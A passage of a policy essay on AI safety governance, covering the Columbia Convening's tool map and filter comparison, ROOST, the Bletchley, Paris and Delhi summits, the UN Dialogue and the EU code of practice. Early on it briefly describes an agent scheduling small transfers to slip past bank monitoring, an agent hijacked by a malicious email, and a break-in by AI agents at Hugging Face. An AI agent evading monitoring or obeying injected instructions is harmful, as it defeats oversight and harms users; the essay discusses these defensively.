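The work on agents has aged best. Most safety tools at the time checked a single piece of text or a single image, but an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. François and colleagues imagine a banking agent that can check balances, save payment details and schedule transfers. A bank's monitoring might flag one transfer of $30,000 but miss three transfers of $9,999 that the agent schedules for three in the morning. François and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the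 whole sequence of an agent's actions, possibly with a second AI system.

Stronger protection usually makes an agent less useful. A filter for malicious instructions hidden in web pages sometimes blocks legitimate work, and an agent that asks permission before every payment needs a person nearby. By the time François and colleagues updated the proceedings in April 2025, companies had made very different choices. OpenAI's Operator asked users to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. Convergence's Proxy had no such defences, and an attacker could take control of it with a single malicious email.

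François and colleagues compare the harms of AI with those of cars. A car safety standard can protect only the driver, or also passengers, pedestrians and the people who breathe the exhaust, and a bigger car may be safer for its owner but more dangerous for everyone else. AI developers similarly tend to focus on users. François and colleagues want more attention to people subject to decisions about welfare payments, policing and military targets. They also want developers to record where data and components came from, as makers of safety-critical equipment do.

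The direction on public participation is the least developed. It lists ten places where communities could contribute, from training data to incident reports, but the main questions remain open, including why anyone would take part. Studies of blood donation suggest that paying people can reduce participation, while asking them to improve a company's product without pay could amount to free labour.

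### One row of the tool map

The map covers five kinds of risk: harm to children, other harmful content, bias, loss of privacy, and attacks on the model itself. For each, François and colleagues listed the tools available at five stages of work on a system, then described what was missing. This is a shortened version of the row on child safety:

| Stage | Tools listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data for training and tests | A closed set of prompts from the charity Thorn, and two collections of predatory chat messages | Few datasets, only in English, and hard to share legally |
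| Adjusting the model | None | Few tools and little published research |
| Filtering | Mainly tools that recognise known abuse images | New and AI-generated images |
| Testing | A general safety benchmark, and a closed list of models known to produce abuse images | No open benchmark for child safety |
| Monitoring | Watermarks and deepfake detectors | Few tools |

The filtering stage shows why the gaps matter. A tool such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA turns an image into a string of numbers that barely changes when someone resizes the image. A platform compares this string with a database of strings from abuse images that investigators have already identified. A match is strong evidence that the image is one of these, and the platform can check for matches without storing any illegal images. But a newly generated image has no entry in the database, so this method misses it.

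A small developer preparing an open image model in late 2024 could check its training data for known child sexual abuse material if Microsoft approved its access to PhotoDNA. It would have found no open benchmark for testing whether the finished model could produce such material, and running its own tests might have broken the law. A general discussion of "AI safety" could easily miss this problem, but the map describes it specifically enough for a funder to act on.

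However, the row omits the Content Safety API, a free tool that Google has offered to approved organisations since 2018 to help them find previously unseen abuse images. The tool isn't open, but neither are several others on the map. The omission is surprising because a Google DeepMind employee was in the working group and François herself praised the tool in February 2025.

### Comparing 20 content filters

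A content filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks anything that breaks the rules. François and colleagues compared 20 of them by features such as languages, types of input, licence and size. Thirteen worked only in English, only one could check images as well as text, and only two could explain their decisions. Meta, Google and NVIDIA, which all had staff at the meeting, made 11 of the 20. Developers who want to depend less on the largest companies for models may still depend on them for safeguards.

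A developer can't tell from the comparison which filter works best. For nearly all 20 filters, the performance entry refers readers to the maker's own documentation, and nobody ran them all on the same test. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If one message in a thousand is harmful, it will block 90 harmful messages and 1,998 harmless ones out of every 100,000. A developer needs to know both rates for its own users and languages, because they can vary a lot. For example, Google's filter, Perspective API, rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

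François and colleagues acknowledge that there is no common test for filters and propose a standard form for describing them. They also want a "cookbook" for developers, filters for speech and video, and settings that developers can adjust. These are reasonable requests from people who build products, and they don't require a new theory of safety.

### How different was the approach?

The main work in the convening's proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, started from existing lists of risks. François and colleagues say that these lists are biased and probably over-represent the views of AI developers, but they used them to examine how people apply current categories. As a result, the tool map is organised around categories that companies already use, and it has no row for most of the harms that participants thought were missing.

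The main work covered accidental harm and deliberate misuse by people with little skill. It left out attacks by highly capable people, most changes to how developers train models, and effects on jobs, education and the environment. The map also omitted military use, though participants insisted that no discussion of AI safety could be credible without it. François and colleagues discuss these subjects elsewhere in the proceedings, often at length, but offer few tools for addressing them.

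Content filters are the clearest example of the tension. François and colleagues write that narrow measures such as filtering are poorly suited to many of the wider problems they describe, yet they give filters their own section. These positions are mostly compatible, because a developer releasing a product next month can install a filter but can't reform military procurement. Still, the most distinctive ideas in the proceedings are the furthest from practical use.

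Government institutes and frontier developers mostly test models, often before release. The convening was instead mainly for people who build products on models that someone else trained, and it treated safety as a property of the whole product and its setting. A model that is safe enough to help write advertisements may be dangerous in a hospital, whatever its score on a general test.

### Does openness make AI safer?

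François and colleagues conclude that openness can improve safety by allowing independent scrutiny, local safeguards and oversight from more cultures. This may be right, but the hosts believed it before the meeting, and the meeting didn't test it. François and colleagues also define openness to include public governance, which makes it easier to conclude that openness improves oversight.

The case for openness is strongest when outsiders need something that a closed service doesn't provide. For example, testers need the probability that a filter assigns to each item to properly measure the trade-off between missed harms and false alarms, but some closed services return only a decision. Open weights also protect developers from sudden changes, such as the withdrawal of Codex.

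Supporters often point to computer security. François and colleagues quote officials at the US cybersecurity agency, who wrote that most security experts think open-source security tools help defenders more than attackers. The comparison is limited because users have good reason to install a corrected version of a program, but people who want to misuse an open-weight model will keep the old copy. Open software can also fail badly. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, which defends open tools, cites Log4j, a component whose serious flaw showed how much can depend on a few developers.

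In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some highly capable models might soon be too dangerous to release openly. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. They found insufficient evidence for many of the claimed dangers. Kapoor and Bommasani both attended the San Francisco meeting.

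Marginal risk is a good standard, but the size of that risk changes as models improve. For hacking, assessing it now means asking what an attacker can do with the best open model that they couldn't do with a closed one whose developer might block their account, and how quickly defenders can fix the flaws. In early 2024, nobody had evidence like the cheap, working attacks that GLM-5.3 has since built on Firefox. Because the convening set aside highly capable attackers, its main work doesn't answer the strongest objection to open weights.

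An incident in July 2026 supports the case for open models. Hugging Face couldn't use closed American models to work out the extent of a break-in by agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, and contain it, according to the Institute of Global Politics' *Openness as Antidote*. It turned to a Chinese open-weight model, which helped limit the damage. One incident can't show how often such things happen, but it does show that restricting open models could also hurt defenders.

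Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, raise a different problem, which is that an open release may achieve very little. They distinguish between what a developer releases, what other people can do with it, and what good comes of that. In their fictional example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect, with its weights, code and training data and a permissive licence. It hopes that speakers of the dialect will adapt the model for their own schools and services. This could fail because:

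- the community can't afford the necessary computing power or lacks the skills
- restrictive rules, or exclusion from the wider AI community, get in the way
- people don't realise that "open source" means they may change the model
- another organisation owns the training data and closes later versions
- local institutions can't maintain their version without the original developer's help.

The paper contains no data and doesn't address whether openness makes AI safer. But its reasoning applies to the convening's claim about independent scrutiny. Publishing a model's weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't provide people to do it.

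### What followed, and what the convening caused

The convening directly produced the background paper, the tool map and the filter comparison. François and colleagues intended to hold further workshops, but in mid-2026 the Institute of Global Politics still described only two meetings in the series. The first meeting has influenced research more than the second. Paris and Rismani cite the first meeting's framework but not the second's proceedings, and in 2026 *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine, published an article based on the framework.

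The hosts' best-known success is ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that makes free safety software for online platforms and AI developers. It launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, less than three months after the San Francisco meeting, so it would be easy to assume that the meeting led to it. The dates suggest otherwise:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A task force that includes François calls for collective investment in open safety tools |
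| February 2024 | Columbia announces a consortium to map such tools, with funding from Google, Discord and several foundations |
| September 2024 | The consortium runs a workshop at Stanford |
| November 2024 | The Columbia Convening meets in San Francisco |
| February 2025 | The consortium becomes ROOST, with $28 million in initial funding |

François, Willner and Juliet Shen, who became ROOST's head of product, all helped to run the September workshop listed in Stanford Law School's *Stronger Together* (2024). ROOST would very probably have existed without the convening. Mozilla's *ROOST* claims only that the convening helped shape some of the project's priorities and created a community ready to work with it. That is plausible, and François gives one example in *Launching ROOST*: Google DeepMind staff had been engaging with the project since the convening. Neither account identifies a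 priority that changed, and both come from people with an interest in the project's success.

ROOST has since produced working software. It says Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey, its system for detecting abuse. In July 2025 it bought the technology of a start-up called Cove, which it then rebuilt as Coop, a free program for reviewing harmful content. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) explains that this took several months because customers couldn't run the original product on their own computers.

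In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects previously unseen child abuse images and works with Coop. Approved organisations can use it for free, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). This helps with the gap in filtering shown in the tool map, though users still have to apply to a large developer for access. OpenAI had earlier spent several months working with ROOST on an open-weight classifier that developers can run themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

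ROOST is a useful but limited counterweight to large firms. Small platforms can now get tools that they couldn't afford to build. But Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox were among ROOST's founding partners, and ROOST depends on large companies for some of its detection technology. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap had not joined at launch, and that ROOST would let each platform write its own rules. ROOST also gives outsiders no say over which models a frontier developer trains or releases.

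The convening's influence on the Paris summit is harder to trace. François, Bdeir and Péran had promised that its results would "directly shape the agenda and actions" of the summit. The proceedings say only that the results informed "relevant parts" of it, without naming them. The most visible connection is ROOST. François thanked President Macron's team for making it a key outcome.

The French organisers needed little persuading, since Barrot and Anne Bouverot, who became Macron's envoy for the summit, had both signed the 2023 statement. Another envoy, Martin Tisné, had attended the first convening, and François thanked the summit's envoys together with Dunn, who facilitated both meetings. These connections made it unusually easy for the convening's ideas to reach a government, but they also make it likely that the French organisers would have heard many of them anyway.

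## What outside groups gained around the AI summits and at the United Nations

Few outside groups had the Columbia hosts' connections to the organisers of the Paris summit. Since Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, most have had to write open letters, hold their own events nearby, answer official consultations or hope for an invitation.

### Bletchley Park: the letter and the people inside

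Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". Three British organisations coordinated the letter: the TUC, a federation of 48 unions with about 5.5 million members; the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights; and Connected by Data, which wants communities to have more say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla among the signatories.

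The signatories objected that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also thought the summit focused too much on speculative dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted affected communities to have an equal place at the summit and in the work that followed. But the full letter, which the TUC published, didn't propose a law or any wording for the summit's declaration. That probably made it easier for 100 groups to sign, but it gave the government little it could act on in two days. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, so they had presumably settled most of the text before the letter arrived.

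Some critics attended the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the AI Now Institute, which had also signed the letter, under academia and civil society. That section also includes the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is part of the British state, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is part of the Chinese state, so counting everyone in it as civil society would exaggerate how many independent groups attended.

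During the summit, twelve of the civil society participants, including Camille François, who later co-organised the Columbia Convening, published a joint statement, AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues*. Its demands were more specific than the letter's. The twelve wanted laws requiring independent testing of AI systems, with regulators and researchers deciding what access evaluators get, and immediate government action on harms that researchers had already documented. They also said that the government had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, so they couldn't speak for the rest.

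On the second day, several governments and frontier developers agreed that states would test new models before release, according to the UK government. This partly met the attendees' demand that companies should not be left to assess themselves. The attendees' statement probably did not cause the agreement, because Sunak had announced a British testing institute the week before. The agreement was also voluntary. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that several of the companies had still not given the institute access to models before release, roughly as the attendees had warned.

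### Why Britain kept the meeting small

The government wanted a "small, but focused group", according to a press release that the local news site NEN republished, and it wanted that group to discuss mainly frontier AI. There is a good case for this, because the organisers had two days to get the United States, China and several rival companies to agree on something, and more subjects and parties would have made that harder. The testing agreement, which was among the most concrete results of any of the summits, came out of the second day, when the government restricted the talks to an even smaller group.

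Secrecy about the guest list is harder to defend. Byline Times reported in *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* that when campaigners asked the responsible ministry who was coming, about two weeks before the summit, officials said they did not confirm attendees so far in advance. The published list is dated 31 October, the day before the summit began, which was too late for anyone to argue that an important group was missing.

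The government did consult people who weren't invited to the summit. It held or supported 24 events with partners such as the Royal Society and the industry association techUK, and ministers attended most of them. According to the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, one was a private roundtable on AI for the public good, whose results were meant to be used directly in planning the summit. Participants at the events raised concerns about bias, deepfakes and job losses, and some warned that complicated rules would favour the largest companies.

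However, the government had asked for these views after publishing the summit's five objectives, so participants could add to the discussion but had little chance of changing its subject. The UK government also said that its summary of the events represented neither its own policy nor a consensus. The summary contains one small gain, a promise that the new AI Safety Institute would examine bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks, but the promise on bias lasted only until the government narrowed the institute's remit in February 2025.

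### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

The AI Fringe was independent of the summit and ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, mainly at the British Library in London, according to AIhub's *AI Fringe* (2023). The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's account of the week names Milltown Partners, a communications consultancy, as the organiser. The programme covered much more than frontier models, and the speakers came from industry, universities and civil society. Milltown Partners later edited the AI Fringe report with the AI company Faculty, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Connected by Data and the research programme Responsible AI UK.

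Connected by Data also convened the People's Panel on AI, which brought eleven members of the public, chosen by lottery, to sessions at the Fringe. They questioned speakers and worked out recommendations together. The panel was the only part of the week in which ordinary citizens had time to learn about the subject before giving their views. But it did not meet at Bletchley, and no government had promised to respond to it.

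The panel's eleven members had more influence on researchers than on what governments agreed. The Fringe report gave them their own chapter, alongside chapters from academia, civil society and industry. A later British research programme, Public Voices in AI, worked with them as an example of meaningful public inclusion, according to UKAIRS, a British symposium on AI research.

### Paris: ten thousand answers before the summit

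France consulted people on a much larger scale before its AI Action Summit of February 2025. Between September and December 2024, a coalition ran one consultation for citizens and another for experts. The coalition's members were Make.org, which runs online consultations; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; two academic institutes; and the French Digital Council, which advises the government. According to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*, the insurer AXA, the consultancy Capgemini Invent and the non-profit Fathom supported the citizens' consultation. AXA and Capgemini have commercial interests in AI, but that doesn't show that they influenced the results.

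More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts took part, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The citizens answered one question, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, which is also the title of the report on their replies (2024). They chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. Asking people how to shape AI also doesn't particularly invite them to say that a certain kind of system shouldn't exist.

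Both groups wanted stronger regulation. According to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, the main concerns included thresholds for unacceptable risk, ways to hold companies to their commitments, and a place for civil society. The coalition also hoped the summit would start a regular process for governing AI, like the climate conferences that followed the 1992 Rio summit. *AI and Democracy* explains that the coalition planned to give the organisers a summary in December, two months before the summit. The summary therefore had a reasonable chance of affecting the text, unlike the Bletchley letter.

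The agenda in Paris was wider. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists five streams of work: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The Bletchley letter's signatories had accused Britain of neglecting several of these subjects. But France chose the themes before the consultations opened, so the consultations can't explain them. The letter might have had some influence, as might the French government's wish to promote its AI industry and distinguish its summit from Britain's.

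About 60 countries signed the final statement, and the United States and Britain refused. The signatories endorsed inclusive and sustainable AI, mentioned the environment and the future of work, and wanted to avoid market concentration. On safety, they only noted the voluntary commitments companies had made at earlier summits. The statement contained no risk thresholds and no penalties for companies that broke their promises, although both were among the consultation's main concerns.

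The clearest case of an outside group's work entering an official document in Paris is a pledge on AI in the workplace, in which companies made commitments on training, privacy and the rights of people who label data for AI systems. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* reports that the organisation's guidelines informed the pledge. Partnership on AI is a non-profit with many civil society members, but Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016. It had detailed guidelines ready when somebody needed a text, and companies already knew it well, an advantage that a patients' group or a small union rarely has.

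Outside groups also gained money and new organisations. Creative Commons' *The AI Action Summit* (2025) welcomed the launch of Current AI and ROOST. Through Current AI, foundations, governments and private investors jointly fund AI in the public interest. ROOST makes free safety tools, and the Columbia meeting may have influenced its priorities. The new funding and organisations could turn out to matter more than a sentence in the declaration. They are also easier for governments and companies to accept than a rule, because they don't require anyone to stop doing anything.

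Days before the summit, the think tank Renaissance Numérique complained that civil society is usually heard only after decisions have been made, in a "performative and tick-the-box manner". This seems somewhat unfair to the Paris consultations, which ended before the summit, but fair about their result. Renaissance Numérique had spent 2024 discussing AI governance with more than 40 experts, and it proposed three measures to include civil society more meaningfully. It then helped run an official side event on empowering civil society on the summit's last day.

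Some people who worry most about catastrophic risks thought Paris had become too broad. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity", the same phrase the letter's signatories had used about Bletchley for nearly the opposite reason. But wider participation should not be blamed for the weak safety commitments, because a small meeting would have faced the same American government. Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, and his vice president used the summit to argue against heavy regulation.

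### Delhi: more people, same main stage

India recorded 600,000 participants at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Much of the increase presumably came from the large public exhibition held alongside the summit. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, credit India with holding the first of these summits open to people without an invitation. India also gave non-Western countries a much bigger part in the discussion and made "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it depends on, a main theme.

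Outside groups could attend the summit, but they were left out of the main sessions. Alanoca and Okolo report criticism from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who noted that the heads of large technology companies appeared on the fourth day while civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions. Nelson was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

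Alanoca and Okolo also cite an Indian digital rights group's analysis of the programme, which found little room for questions about accountability or the distribution of power. This is better evidence than an anecdote about one panel because a programme shows how the organisers divided the time. Okolo isn't neutral, having signed the 2023 statement by attendees at Bletchley, but the scheduling is easy to check. The organisers could sideline critics without banning them from speaking, by scheduling them in an empty room.

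Many of the people at the edge of the official programme met elsewhere in Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo name a symposium on participatory AI, a research colloquium for the Global South, and AI Safety Connect, among others. They think such events have become more formal as the official agendas have moved away from safety and governance. This gives outsiders better discussions but could make it easier for a host government to leave them out of its own.

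### How the UN chose its scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where all governments can discuss policy with other groups. Earlier forums such as the G7 were open to only a few governments.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of a country or an employer. Anyone could apply through an open call. The UN secretary-general then proposed a list, aiming to balance regions, disciplines and genders, with no more than two people from the same country or institution. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

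These rules spread the seats much more widely than a frontier developer or a single government would. But they select people for scientific expertise, so a union or patients' group has no right to nominate a representative. Governments also have the final vote.

The members wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They warned that safeguards weren't keeping up with AI's growing abilities, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, recognised several of civil society's long-standing concerns in the report, including the concentration of power in a few companies, but were disappointed that the panel rarely named the companies or governments responsible. The panel may have some reason to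 be tactful about governments, since its members need the General Assembly's approval, but three months is also very little time to establish who is responsible.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and sources disagree on its size. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200. Some of these figures may count registrations and others attendees.

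Outside groups had more ways to contribute to the UN Dialogue than to any of the summits. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, spent months collecting views online, in person and in writing. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of participant, according to Aneja and Gupta. The chairs also asked how to organise the meeting, and invited governments and other groups to apply to co-chair its thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. APC, an association of digital rights groups, gave a keynote speech in a plenary session on the second day (APC, 2026).

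The timetable still kept governments and everyone else partly separate. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists plenary sessions for governments, then a separate one for all participants. The four themes mostly grouped topics governments had listed when they created the Dialogue, so the consultation had limited influence over the agenda. Five coalitions of civil society groups thanked the chairs for their openness but found few opportunities to talk directly with governments, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They also thought women and Indigenous peoples had too small a role.

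The day after the Dialogue, civil society, universities and UN bodies held an event at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The 180 participants included 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The Dialogue's two chairs came to answer questions, which is more attention than the AI Fringe got from the hosts of Bletchley. Participants' main complaint, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), was that they couldn't see how their contributions affected any outcome. Three months earlier, the Global South Alliance's *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) had asked the UN to clarify how it selected participants from outside government, and not to treat civil society and companies as one group of "stakeholders", because their power is so different.

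The chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It wasn't a treaty or a negotiated declaration, and it committed nobody to anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the need to reduce gaps in computing power, data and skills
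- human rights, and especially the protection of children
- the need for governments to cooperate with each other and with other groups.

Governments' statements help explain why the chairs went no further. EJIL: Talk! found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law, while Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries, the Group of 77 and China, didn't mention human rights at all. Nearly everyone could support wider access to AI. Aneja and Gupta object that this emphasis presumes more AI is good for poor countries and avoids the question of who profits. Their objection is fair, but many of the governments asking for access represent those countries, and campaigners from elsewhere shouldn't assume they know better.

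The absence of the United States was probably a bigger limitation than the format. Most frontier developers are American, and six large American companies signed the White House Accord with their government less than three months later. The UN also has no power to enforce anything the Dialogue might agree on, as Aneja and Gupta point out.

### Demands and final texts

| Meeting | What outside groups asked for | What the final text contained |
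|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Equal seats for affected communities, action on existing harms, and binding rules | References to bias, privacy and the role of civil society, but commitments mainly about frontier AI |
| Paris, 2025 | Risk thresholds, accountability for companies' promises, and a lasting role for civil society | Inclusion, work and the environment, with no thresholds or penalties |
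| Delhi, 2026 | A place in the main discussions, and attention to power and accountability | Voluntary initiatives, largely on wider access to AI, with no binding duties for developers |
| Geneva, 2026 | Bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, and compulsory human rights assessments | Human rights as an area of emerging agreement, with no ban among the four areas |

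Outside groups have been fairly successful at getting subjects mentioned in the texts, but have had little success getting obligations included. The number of participants rose from about 150 at Bletchley to hundreds of thousands in Delhi, but the texts did not become any more binding.

One explanation is that governments write these texts by consensus, so one important country can remove a sentence that thousands of participants support. If so, a group might achieve more by persuading its own government months beforehand than by attending the meeting. A British union could ask officials in London to propose a specific clause on workers before the draft was final. This would be much harder for groups whose governments don't listen to them, and those groups have the most to gain from an international forum.

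The texts also don't capture all of the groups' influence. Groups meet allies at summits, journalists report their complaints, and an official may remember an argument years later. But these benefits are hard to trace, and the people who describe them may be biased because they have usually spent a lot of money to attend.

### Visas, money and the calendar

To follow the whole process, a digital rights group in Nairobi with three employees would have to send one of them to Delhi in February 2026, Geneva in July, New York in May 2027 and Geneva again for the next summit. That would require visas for three destinations, four long flights and several weeks away from other work. A frontier developer can easily afford to send a different specialist to each meeting.

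MAP-AI, a network that promotes wider participation in AI governance, told the UN that groups from poorer countries have limited money and that organisers should plan for this. After Geneva, the five coalitions asked the UN to help with visas, especially for people from the Global South. They also wanted more regional and online consultations, and a way for people to contribute if they couldn't attend or didn't get to speak. Visas may become a bigger problem when the Dialogue moves to New York, because the United States restricts entry for citizens of many countries.

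Scheduling can also exclude people. The Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made it hard for many people from East Asia and Muslim communities to attend. In Geneva, the coalitions asked organisers to tell speakers clearly when they were on the list and to make changes to panels at least two weeks in advance. Many visa applications take longer than two weeks, so someone added to a panel late might still be unable to come.

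These problems are easier to solve than disagreements between governments. A host could publish the dates a year ahead, check them against religious holidays, reserve money for travel, and give civil society some places in the main sessions. These steps wouldn't guarantee influence, but a host that doesn't take them is selecting participants partly by wealth and nationality.

Switzerland can do better when it hosts the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Its foreign ministry told the July meeting that organisers must include other groups from the start. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help design the agenda, and want financial support for participants, since Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities. They are wary of the city's record as a host. At the AI for Good summit that a UN agency held there in 2025, almost half the speakers came from technology companies, and Alanoca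 and Okolo say the organisers censored a talk by the researcher Abeba Birhane.

The second UN Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as chairs. It has a harder task than the first. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the central difficulty as getting every country past the lowest common denominator. According to the Center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs must look for "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI, which will feed into a UN review in September 2027. Their mandate describes the consultations on that text as intergovernmental. Other groups can keep sending submissions and speaking at the Dialogue, but they will have no formal part in deciding what the text says unless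 the chairs open up the drafting.

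## What happens when many parties write the rules together

Some of the outside groups that tried to influence non-binding government texts at the summits and in Geneva joined a process in Brussels with more at stake. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, have further duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that legislators added these rules late and left them fairly vague. The Act called for a code of practice to supply the detail. Companies can refuse to sign the code, but they must still obey the Act.

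### A thousand participants and thirteen authors

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, other industry bodies, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts. The office, part of the European Commission, checked who was eligible. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Four working groups then dealt with transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and governance.

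Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them from independent experts who had applied. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Rishi Bommasani, who attended the Columbia Convening in San Francisco that November.

Everyone else could comment but had no vote on the wording. A thousand people can't draft a legal text together, so some arrangement like this was unavoidable, but it made each participant's influence depend on how much time the thirteen had for listening. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft came out 21 days after the deadline for those comments, so reading them all meant getting through about 17 a day, weekends included, while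 also rewriting the text. The chairs warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them.

### The developers' own meetings

Model developers attended the plenaries and working groups like everybody else, but also had workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says this was because the code is mainly addressed to them. The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office promised all participants high-level minutes.

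*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, argues that the workshops gave developers an unfair advantage. The two campaign groups interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

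About 350 other organisations could take part only in the large meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. According to the investigation, participants couldn't unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, said that there was no chat either, and that people could react to speakers only with emojis. Insiders said they never received the promised minutes of the workshops.

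Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. That was true of the number of organisations but not of their access to the chairs. If about 30 companies share an hour with the chairs, each gets about two minutes, compared with about ten seconds each when 350 organisations share the hour.

The argument is about whether the workshops were justified, since nobody disputes that they took place. There is good reason to meet developers separately, because they know things about their models that nobody else does and a code they couldn't follow would be useless. But this doesn't explain why civil society had to wait for its own workshop until after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. Nor does it excuse missing minutes, though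 the evidence for those comes from unnamed sources. As the process neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while it was working on the code. Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, owned the second firm, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, counted Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants' work included reviewing or summarising written comments, which could matter a lot because the chairs had hundreds to read. No one has shown that the consultants distorted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor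 of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

When the groups published, the Commission had not replied to their questions. In June 2025 they took the matter of the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). By then, they said, the Commission still hadn't responded to their criticism (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

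### How discrimination moved down the list

The code contains a list of systemic risks that every developer of the most advanced models has to assess. If a risk isn't on the list, the developer has more freedom to decide that it doesn't apply. Large-scale illegal discrimination started on the list and ended up off it:

| Version | Written comments due | Status of large-scale illegal discrimination |
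|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 28 November | On the list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | 15 January | On the list, with a new group of optional risks below it |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | 30 March | Among the optional risks |
| Final code, 10 July 2025 | No further round | Off the list, but developers must consider fundamental rights when looking for other systemic risks |

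Between the second and third drafts, Google and Microsoft both asked in their lobbying papers to make checks for discrimination optional, in identical words, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The third draft made this change, requiring developers to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

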